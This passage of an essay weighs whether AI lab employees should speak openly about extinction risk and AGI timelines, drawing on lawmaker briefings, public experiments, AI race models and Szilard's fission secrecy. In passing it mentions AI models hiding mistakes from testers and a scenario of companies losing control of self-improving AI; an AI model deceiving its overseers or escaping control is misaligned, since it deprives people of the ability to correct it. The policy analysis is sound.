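ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has kept the most systematic record of how politicians react. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the briefings that García Martínez gave for the group to more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three agreed to publicly support a campaign that describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording.

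She counted actions that took effort or carried some risk for politicians, such as a public signature or an introduction to a colleague. She gave compliments little weight, because politicians are polite and won't tell a visitor that she has wasted their time. Several MPs and their staff also told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. In Morris's terms, these listeners already expected bias towards reassurance, so a warning was less likely to count against the person who gave it.

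García Martínez found that it mattered who seemed to be making the claim. If she simply said that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she had no standing to persuade him. So she began with the one-sentence statement of 2023 and let him read the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies, before she explained the problem. Her success therefore depended partly on people who had already risked their reputations, and an employee who waits for the subject to become respectable is relying on others to take that risk.

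ControlAI first approached politicians interested in AI, later emailed more widely, and followed up persistently with those who didn't reply. The politicians who agreed to a 45-minute briefing were presumably more curious than those who never answered. The results show that a blunt warning needn't end the conversation, but they can't show that bluntness works better than tact, because no one gave a milder briefing to a similar group of politicians.

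The campaign has kept growing. An appraisal that recommends funding the group, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 signatories from several parties after sixteen months, along with two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. That is impressive for about three full-time advisers, but the signatories are still fewer than one in ten members of those legislatures. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

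### Congressional staff in 2023

Akash Wasil, who was then working at the Center for AI Safety, tried something similar in Washington in May and June 2023. He sent a mass email to congressional staff who handle technology policy and got 50 to 70 meetings. He described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with a writer called hath. Most of the staffers were busy, open-minded and grateful that someone would answer basic questions, though he had half expected them to laugh at extinction as science fiction. Some were already worried.

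This is weaker evidence for bluntness than it first appears, because Wasil wasn't especially blunt. He mentioned loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and rarely made them his main point. He later thought he should have emphasised them more. His meetings show that staff tolerated the subject, but not how they would have reacted if he had talked about little else.

Tolerance also didn't lead to much action. Many staffers were glad that someone was thinking about extinction but did not intend to work on it themselves. Wasil counted about four, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot and were well placed to help with legislation. A commenter on the dialogue who had been trying to do policy work in Washington since 2018 was more sceptical, and said that many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen.

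Wasil met more resistance from other people who worried about AI. He consulted ten to twenty AI policy specialists before he began, and one fairly prominent person told him outright not to do it. He found that the culture among such people in Washington discouraged plain speaking much more than he had expected. He thought a few of them really would lose influence if they were completely direct, but that they applied this concern too widely and were holding back useful work.

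One commenter on Soares's post who now favours candour had co-written a report, mostly in 2023, and recalled remarkable resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI". The commenter thought that pushing harder then would have been counterproductive, but that this was no longer true by 2025. Reticence that was sensible when someone adopted it can therefore become out of date before she reconsiders it.

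### What officials say without prompting

Advocates selected all of these samples in some way, so it helps to look at a meeting that no campaigner arranged. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Min, reports that members of both parties voiced anxieties about AI at a congressional roundtable in April 2026. The story says that the discussion turned to existential concerns. But the first worries it reports are more ordinary, such as AI-made pornography of real people and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, so lawmakers who are anxious about AI may not have extinction in mind.

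By September 2026 some senators had gone further. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and called the company's conduct reckless. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* also cites reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent, was planning a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" and a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

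That same month, Jacob Coxon and two of his former colleagues at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. It would be hard to argue that such warnings had made Congress unwilling to take up the subject. But Hawley was asking about a real attack, and he might have sent the same letter if the three researchers had said nothing. These events are therefore better evidence that plain warnings did no obvious damage than that they did much good.

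### Experiments on the public

Randomised experiments don't depend on who agreed to a meeting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, or promoted its benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about various dangers.

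Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, so these readers didn't simply dismiss talk of extinction. The headlines didn't make them less concerned about AI's immediate harms, as critics had feared they would. Every group worried more about those harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments provide little evidence about credibility, though. Participants read headlines rather than listening to a person, and someone can become more worried about a danger while thinking less of whoever mentioned it. Hoes and Gilardi also studied ordinary adults, not legislators. To test the argument for reticence directly, researchers could have the same AI company employee give a mild warning to some officials and a blunt one to others, then ask both groups how much they trusted her on a different question. They would also need to ask again months later, since the argument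 is about whether officials will listen next time.

An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, wrote under Soares's post that they used to think it best to recruit people through more acceptable worries and bring up extinction later. They persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists who oppose generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The PauseAI organiser now thinks that extinction should come first. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a milder message must be more persuasive.

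Understatement can even provoke the suspicion it is meant to avoid. Another commenter noted that people are often told to worry about unlikely events because the consequences would be enormous, and have learned to ignore such arguments. A researcher who thinks the risk is 25% but calls it a remote possibility may sound more like she is trying to trick people with big numbers than if she gave her real estimate.

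### The charge that fear is marketing

A company that says its product could destroy the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may pay most attention to that implication. García Martínez found that some British politicians raised this objection themselves and suggested that technology bosses were talking up AI to attract money. She thought the concern was fair, but answered that independent scientists had given the same warning, that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

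Some people called the September 2026 warnings a stunt. The timing made this plausible, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but the details fit the theory badly. Coxon had given up unvested shares, and Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, which was unlikely to help promote the company. Anthropic also declined to comment on the posts when it could have promoted them.

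A chief executive's warning is harder to judge. He may sincerely believe it and also benefit from it, for instance if it leads to rules that his smaller competitors can't afford to follow, as Vance suspected. The benefit doesn't show that the warning is false. But an official who can't assess the technical case has little else to go on, so he can reasonably give more weight to people who lose something by speaking.

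A researcher with a good salary and valuable shares looks less like a saleswoman when she says that nobody knows how to control her company's models than when she praises them. If she fears being accused of marketing, she can say things that would not help sell the models.

### Underclaiming

Another way to avoid sounding like a salesman is to play down what the technology can do. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University who later joined Anthropic, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that people in his field did this too often, making misleading or false claims about AI's limits in reaction to hype.

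One of his main examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested how well 16 computer systems could answer questions about a short passage. When they added a distracting sentence that didn't change the right answer, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. The result was sound, but researchers kept citing it for years as evidence of what current systems couldn't do, even after newer systems had become much better at the task.

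Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous partly because the public can try the systems. If experts say a system can't do something, people who then see it do that will trust the experts less about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. He also thought underclaiming would leave society less prepared for much more powerful systems. The argument from credibility can therefore support candour as well as restraint, because experts can also lose credibility by understating.

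Bowman wrote about claims of what AI can do, and didn't measure whether lab employees understate its dangers. But fear of hype could easily lead people to understate both. A researcher who wants to avoid hype may describe a new model as a clever autocomplete, and her listener will reasonably conclude that it can't be much of a threat. García Martínez met a parliamentary staffer who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An expert who understates AI's abilities to that staffer reinforces his mistake.

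Climate scientists have had a similar argument. James Hansen, then at NASA, claimed in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that his colleagues' caution was keeping the public from hearing about a serious threat. That year he also recalled a lawyer challenging him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the seas could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't think of one on the spot, though he had heard deep concern about the ice sheets in private conversations and emails. He remembered that when John Mercer warned in 1978 that part of the Antarctic ice could collapse, the researchers who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative for doing so.

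Keynyn Brysse and colleagues later looked for this bias by comparing earlier projections with what had since happened. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), they reported that major scientific assessments had underestimated important effects of warming more often than they had overestimated them. They suggested that scientists' professional ideals were partly responsible, since scientists are supposed to be restrained and unemotional, and an undramatic estimate feels more objective.

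That finding makes it more believable that AI researchers lean the same way, but doesn't establish it. Climate scientists could check their projections against thermometers and tide gauges, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction like that, so AI researchers could exaggerate or understate the risk for a long time without finding out. And the bias Brysse and colleagues describe is mostly a habit, whereas strategic reticence is a choice, though the two may be hard to tell apart in someone who has practised both for years.

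### False alarms

The fear of crying wolf has the best evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from another field. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false, apparently because people there had learned to ignore warnings. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

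In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No lab paused, and no catastrophe followed. The letter hadn't predicted one within six months, but many people probably remember it as a false alarm. Someone who shares the signatories' worries can reasonably think the letter came too early and used up attention that would be more valuable now.

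In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He argues that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. In his account, politicians in 2026 were mostly interested in AI's opportunities, even though the danger was much closer than in 2023.

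If Amodei is right, loud warnings in 2023 made it harder to get a hearing in 2026, as the argument for restraint predicts. He has an interest in saying so, since some of the people he criticises want his company to close. Politicians might also have turned to AI's opportunities anyway, because of competition with China and the money involved. Cruz and Vance gave those reasons, and neither complained about people prophesying disaster. But a backlash against tone is plausible, and even Soares accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause one. A commenter on his post made a similar point about climate campaigning. Greta Thunberg could berate world leaders to great effect in 2019, but the commenter doubted that such a speech would be possible now.

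Amodei was criticising a way of speaking, and his essay describes the dangers of AI at length, so an employee can't use it to justify saying nothing. But it gives her good reasons to avoid claiming certainty and to keep her demands in proportion to her evidence.

Whether a warning becomes a false alarm also depends on the probability and period it gives. Suppose a researcher warns that AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, spread evenly, and a listener thinks it equally likely that she is right or that there is no danger. Three years without a catastrophe should lower his belief in her warning only from 50% to 49%, because such a period was likely in either case. If she had warned of a 50% chance within three years, the same period should lower his belief to 33%. A researcher who gives a moderate probability over a long period should therefore lose little credibility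 if nothing happens soon.

Real listeners may remember that she said AI could kill everyone and forget the 10% and the ten years, especially if a newspaper left both out of the headline. She can reduce this danger by also saying what she expects to see in the meantime, such as models that hide their mistakes from the people testing them. If that happens, she has been right about something even though nobody has died. Otherwise, she has a reason to revise her estimate, and the people who trusted her can see her do it.

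Holding back can also damage credibility. Soares worries that someone who tells Congress only about bioweapons will exasperate members when she returns a year later to say that everyone is on course to die. They might reasonably ask when she started to believe this. If she had believed it all along, she would have to explain why she hadn't told them, and they would wonder what else she was leaving out.

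## The argument that revealing how near AGI seems would speed up the race

Even an employee who expects people to believe her might stay quiet because of how they could react. If she says publicly that AGI is two years away, a rival company, an investor or a defence ministry could take her warning as news that two more years of work would be enough to build it. They might then spend more money trying to get there first.

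This is a good reason to hide her timelines only if such listeners would learn something new from her and would respond mainly by racing harder. The argument also assumes that a faster race is more dangerous, which people who worry about AI mostly accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, argues that racing would leave less time to work on alignment and draw resources away from it. People disagree much more about who would learn what and how they would respond.

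### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, in which case he called it a data hazard, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to encourage others to try it.

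Bostrom also described an attention hazard, where drawing attention to facts or ideas increases a risk even though they are already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options and must work out which would work best. If a government talks constantly about defending against viruses, it may suggest to him that they would make a good weapon.

A researcher who says that AGI is near may create an attention hazard, even though she usually reveals nothing that would help an engineer build it. A minister who had dismissed AGI as science fiction might reconsider when someone from a frontier lab says it is two years away.

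Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. He also said he was cataloguing the ways information can do harm, not weighing them against its benefits. So to justify her silence, an employee who calls her timelines an information hazard still has to estimate how much harm sharing them would do and compare it with the good.

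### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

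Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team that is taking every precaution lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, an overall loss of half a point. This cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to cut corners. Both teams choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

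Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. With n teams, the formula for its safety level is

s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is x/2. A weak team gambles because it is unlikely to win otherwise, while a strong one can afford to be careful. The stronger team still always wins. Its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

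If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between those capabilities divided by e, again up to 1. When e is 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because a rival that close could overtake a more careful team by cutting corners. The gap is below 1 in three quarters of races, and the chance of disaster averaged over all races is 5/12, or about 42%.

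In this example, the danger rises from 0% to 33% to 42% as the teams learn more. But the increase from 33% to 42% depends on the values of e and µ. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the formulas give 0%, 56% and 42%, so teams that already know their own capabilities would be safer if they also knew each other's. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception and added that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

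### Applying the model to timelines

The model is mostly about who is ahead. An employee can say that AGI is two years away without revealing how her company compares with its rivals, so she doesn't seem to be releasing the kind of information that is dangerous in the model.

However, according to a footnote in the paper, AI organisations in 2013 knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. If so, news that AGI is near could help every team work out how capable it is, which in the example would raise the chance of disaster from zero to one in three. But labs now test their own models constantly and can see how quickly they are improving, so they probably learn much less from an outsider's forecast than the teams of 2013 would have.

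The model also fixes the number of teams, whereas an employee may be most afraid of attracting new ones. Its formulas show that adding teams can raise the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams that know no team's capability, including their own, take every precaution. Three such teams would run a 33% chance of disaster, and five a 60% chance.

The model also cannot represent someone who discovers that AGI is more valuable or more dangerous than he had thought, because it always sets the value of success at 1 and disaster at 0. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a model with a separate cost for a catastrophe that would hit every country, including the one that caused it. A selfish government can prefer a moratorium if that cost is high enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two companies that care only about profit. The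 companies race when the risk of disaster is low, but when it is high, each holds back out of self-interest, provided the other does too. At risk levels in between, they could settle into either pattern.

The effect of a warning about AGI depends on which part people remember. A researcher who says only that AGI is two years away makes it more tempting to pursue. If she adds that nobody knows how to control it, she also gives her listeners a reason to wait. Never discussing timelines would prevent her from doing either. She could instead avoid much of the danger by mentioning the risk whenever she mentions the date, though reporters may still quote only the date.

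### When small leads matter

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model to allow for luck in research, adding a number, m, that sets how decisive a small lead is. If m is 1, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time. If m is 6, it wins about 65% of the time, and a team ahead by 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

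They found that telling countries about each other's capabilities makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because neither expects the laggard to catch up. If they turn out to be close, they cut corners on safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains them little, so sharing this information makes the race safer overall than if each country knew only its own capability. Sharing it is more dangerous only when small leads are very decisive (m above about 6 in their main example). If countries know nobody's capability, including their own, the race is still at least as safe as when each knows only its own.

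Nobody knows how much a small lead matters in AI. If the first lab to automate its research could then pull away from the others, even a small lead might decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect rapid progress tend to believe that small leads matter. A forecast of imminent AGI could therefore make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead.

Proponents of this argument cite the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, British and American officials were much more confident that a bomb was achievable, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later carried out the first test even though some of the physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

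But secrecy can make rivals race too, if they imagine their competitors are further ahead than they really are. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and America hurried to build its own. In 1961 America had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 America had more than 1,000. A lab employee who hints at astonishing unreleased models but gives no details could have a similar effect, because rivals would have to guess how far behind they were.

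People who know they are behind may not give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game where unsafe development earned them more and moved them forward faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led players to take more risks. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the game can't show how people would behave if a mistake could kill everyone.

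### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. German chemists had recently discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy to power or destroy a city. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing research on them.

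In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart pieced together what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing Columbia's results. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he thought important results would be hard to keep from military experts.

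Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, saying that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Weeks passed without one, and the French published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons. When a formal request arrived at the end of March, they replied that it was too late. An American news service had already reported, wrongly, that a group in Washington had made the same discovery before them. They also doubted that every laboratory would obey such a pact, and they feared losing funding if someone else published first. In April they published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. (The true number is about 2.5.)

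Publication soon alerted governments and sped up a race, as Szilard had feared. A British physicist warned his government and began experiments, and three German scientists sent the authorities two separate letters. By the end of April, Germany had held a secret meeting on fission and started a military project, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

Joliot, though, published a measurement that other physicists could use, rather than a forecast. His team thought that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, so a rule against discussing short timelines wouldn't have stopped them from publishing it. The closest equivalent at a frontier lab would be publishing a new training method, which an employee's confidentiality agreement would normally forbid whatever she thinks about AGI.

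Ord describes a closer parallel to timelines. He thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. A government had to commit enormous sums without knowing whether they would be enough, as in an auction where everyone pays their bid but the losers get nothing. When the United States destroyed Hiroshima, the Soviet Union knew the effort would succeed and immediately expanded its programme. An employee who says AGI is near gives rival governments a little of this confidence, but her opinion is much weaker evidence than the bombing was.

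Szilard had more success in 1940, when Columbia agreed to withhold Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The finding meant that physicists could build a reactor with graphite, a form of carbon. German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet scientists published the useful properties of graphite in an American journal that same year, and the countries that most needed the information apparently didn't notice.

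MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises research on Szilard for a nonprofit that works on AI risk, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

The silence also attracted attention. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some foreign scientific journals and saw that articles about nuclear physics had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. The army recalled him from the front the next year, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. (Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, when the names of prominent physicists began to vanish from the journals.)

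Moscow had other clues, however. A physicist had already urged the pursuit of atomic energy for military purposes, drawing largely on research published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet intelligence also reported British and American work on a bomb soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Flyorov's letter is therefore good evidence that an expert can notice when other experts go quiet, but weaker evidence that their silence sped up the Soviet bomb.

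### Who has acted on the argument, and who has disputed it

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its models could do. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and rival companies were rushing to respond, so Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the race by a few months at most.

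In the same document, Anthropic openly said that AI might have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. It published this forecast but hid a demonstration. That was sensible if its aim was to avoid a race, because people had been reading forecasts of powerful AI for years, but tens of billions of dollars came in only after they could try a chatbot for themselves.

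Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised secrecy about timelines in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and said it was keeping many of its reasons secret because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation, and argued that people have financial and political incentives to say that AGI is near.

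Her criticism applies best to someone who announces that AGI is near but won't explain why. Employees who keep their whole forecast private can't use it to raise money or frighten anyone. But they may be tempted to compromise by saying that they can't go into detail but people should be very worried. This has the disadvantages of both disclosure and silence, because rivals still hear that AGI is close and everyone else has no way to check whether the forecast is right.

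In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He wanted the labs to guard their technical secrets much better, but not to keep quiet about timelines. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and would end up running a government project to build superintelligence. That November a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. Reticent employees fear this kind of response, though the commission might have made the same recommendation without his essays. Because Aschenbrenner also argued for an American lead, his essays can't show how officials would respond to someone who gave the same date but asked them to slow down.

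*AI 2027* (2025), co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, comes closer to that. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and everyone dies and another in which people slow down in time. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the scenario made the bad outcome more likely by making it seem unavoidable. Kokotajlo replied that his team had worried from the start about creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he thought that the companies were already racing towards something like this and that the scenario was unlikely to influence them much.

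Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. A reader can evidently take in the whole warning and still think first about the race. But Vance was already worried about competition with China before he read it, so it is hard to say that the scenario made him keener to race.

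The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 gives more support to candour. The post warned that AI might soon be powerful enough to kill everyone. Within about a day, Axios reported, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch" and Senator Chris Murphy was criticising a "blind race to build a death machine first". Even Ted Cruz, who had long argued that regulation would help China win, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. None of these politicians responded by calling for faster AI development, though their statements may not lead to action, and nobody knows what officials in Beijing made of the post.

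### What is left to conceal

Labs now publish much of what an employee might once have hidden. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026). OpenAI had already given rivals a target date in October 2025, when Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

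An individual employee's "two years" would probably add little to this. Rival labs would learn the least from it, because they have similar models of their own. Investors have probably also heard that AGI seems near, since both companies confidentially filed to go public within about a week of each other in June 2026. These companies clearly don't think sounding close to AGI is too dangerous for business. An employee who keeps quiet to avoid exciting investors is withholding something her employer may be happy to tell them.

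The published figures still leave out a lot. Claude could write 80% of Anthropic's code without making the company's research anything like five times faster, because people may still have to choose the experiments, wait for computers to run them and work out what the results mean. An employee may know how much faster the research is going, or that a new model has suddenly become good at a part of the research that used to need people. Even rivals might not know this, and it would be more like Joliot's measurement than his opinion about bombs. She has a better case for withholding a detail like this than for hiding her overall forecast, although her contract will usually bar her from disclosing the detail anyway.

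Labs disclose some details about unreleased models like those that alarmed Mills's sources. In its August risk report, Anthropic described Model 2, an unreleased model that staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic also saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research, but it had become less confident about the risk because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what the models could do. Outsiders know that Model 2 exists but would find it hard to judge how close it is to AGI, and Anthropic may not be certain either.

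Secrecy about such models can encourage racing. Fudenberg and Koh considered companies that see each other's progress only after a delay, when a model comes out. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes it more tempting to break a mutual slowdown. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowledge of rivals is often dangerous, but its teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep changing their speed, and each will hold back only while it can tell that the other is doing the same. Their analysis may be the better guide now that several labs say they would support a verified slowdown, though no such agreement exists yet.

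Silence about unreleased models also leaves governments less time to respond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games that simulated an AI race, warns that people with only public information probably misunderstand what is happening. It suggests that regulators require more transparency, even if only government officials see the results. A confidential report wouldn't reveal anything to investors or rival labs, but it could still encourage the government that receives it to race.

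Suppose a lab has a model that can find security holes in most of the world's software, and uses it internally for four months before releasing it. A government that hears about it at the start has four months to get hospitals and power companies to fix their systems, but one that hears on the day of the release has no time. If a rival lab has built a similar model in the meantime, the secrecy won't have slowed the race either.

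## What silence does to public understanding

When one employee keeps her fears about AI to herself, the public loses one opinion among thousands. If many do, outsiders can end up badly wrong about what AI researchers as a group believe, even though nobody has told them anything false.

Suppose 100 researchers have each estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forty put it at 1%, thirty at 10% and thirty at 40%, so the average is 15.4%. A journalist asks them all for their figures, but 20 of the 30 most worried researchers decline to answer because they want to keep their influence. The other 80 estimates average 9.25%. The journalist also concludes that one researcher in eight puts the risk at 40%, when the true share is three in ten.

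She would get much the same result, an average of 9.4%, if those 20 truthfully replied that the risk is "at least 10%" and she recorded that as 10%. She would also be less likely to notice a problem, because everyone would have answered.

Silence distorts the average only if it is related to what people think. If 20 researchers drawn evenly from the three groups were too busy to reply, the average would still be 15.4%. If 20 of the least worried kept quiet, perhaps because their friends would think them complacent, the average would rise to 19%.

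Officials usually form an impression by meeting a few researchers, not by averaging 100 estimates, so the missing people matter even more. An official who meets three of the 100 at random has about a two in three chance of meeting at least one who puts the risk at 40%. If the 20 reticent researchers avoid such meetings, the chance falls to one in three.

### Working out what people are hiding

An official who knows that researchers hold things back can try to correct for it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a man selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that he knows the exact number. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because if it held even three apples, he would have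 said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well announce the true number.

The same reasoning could expose the reticent researchers. Say that all 100 want to seem as unworried as possible, and that at first none of them answers. The official can't tell them apart, so he assumes that each puts the risk at the group's average, 15.4%. The forty who put it at 1% don't want him to think that, so they speak up. The sixty who are still silent now average 25%, which gives the thirty at 10% a reason to speak up too. That leaves only the thirty at 40%, so the official knows their estimate even though they haven't stated it. Economists call this process unravelling.

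Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is to assume that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". But this assumption is justified only if the buyer can tell that the salesman has withheld something and disclosing it would have cost the salesman nothing.

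Conversations about AI risk don't fit these models very well. A buyer can open the box and count the apples, but nobody can check whether a researcher puts the risk at 1%. Someone who puts it at 40% could say 1% with little fear of getting caught, so people who honestly say 1% can't prove they mean it. Explaining an estimate also takes time. Grossman set aside cases like the doctor who would have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his research on ulcers. Similarly, an alignment researcher with ten minutes in a senator's office may leave out her estimate because she couldn't defend it in that time.

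Outsiders may not notice that anything is missing. Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret bomb project from the disappearance of articles on fission, but he was a physicist and knew which articles to expect. A member of Congress who listens to a podcast about AI safety probably doesn't know what the guest would have said if she had been completely open.

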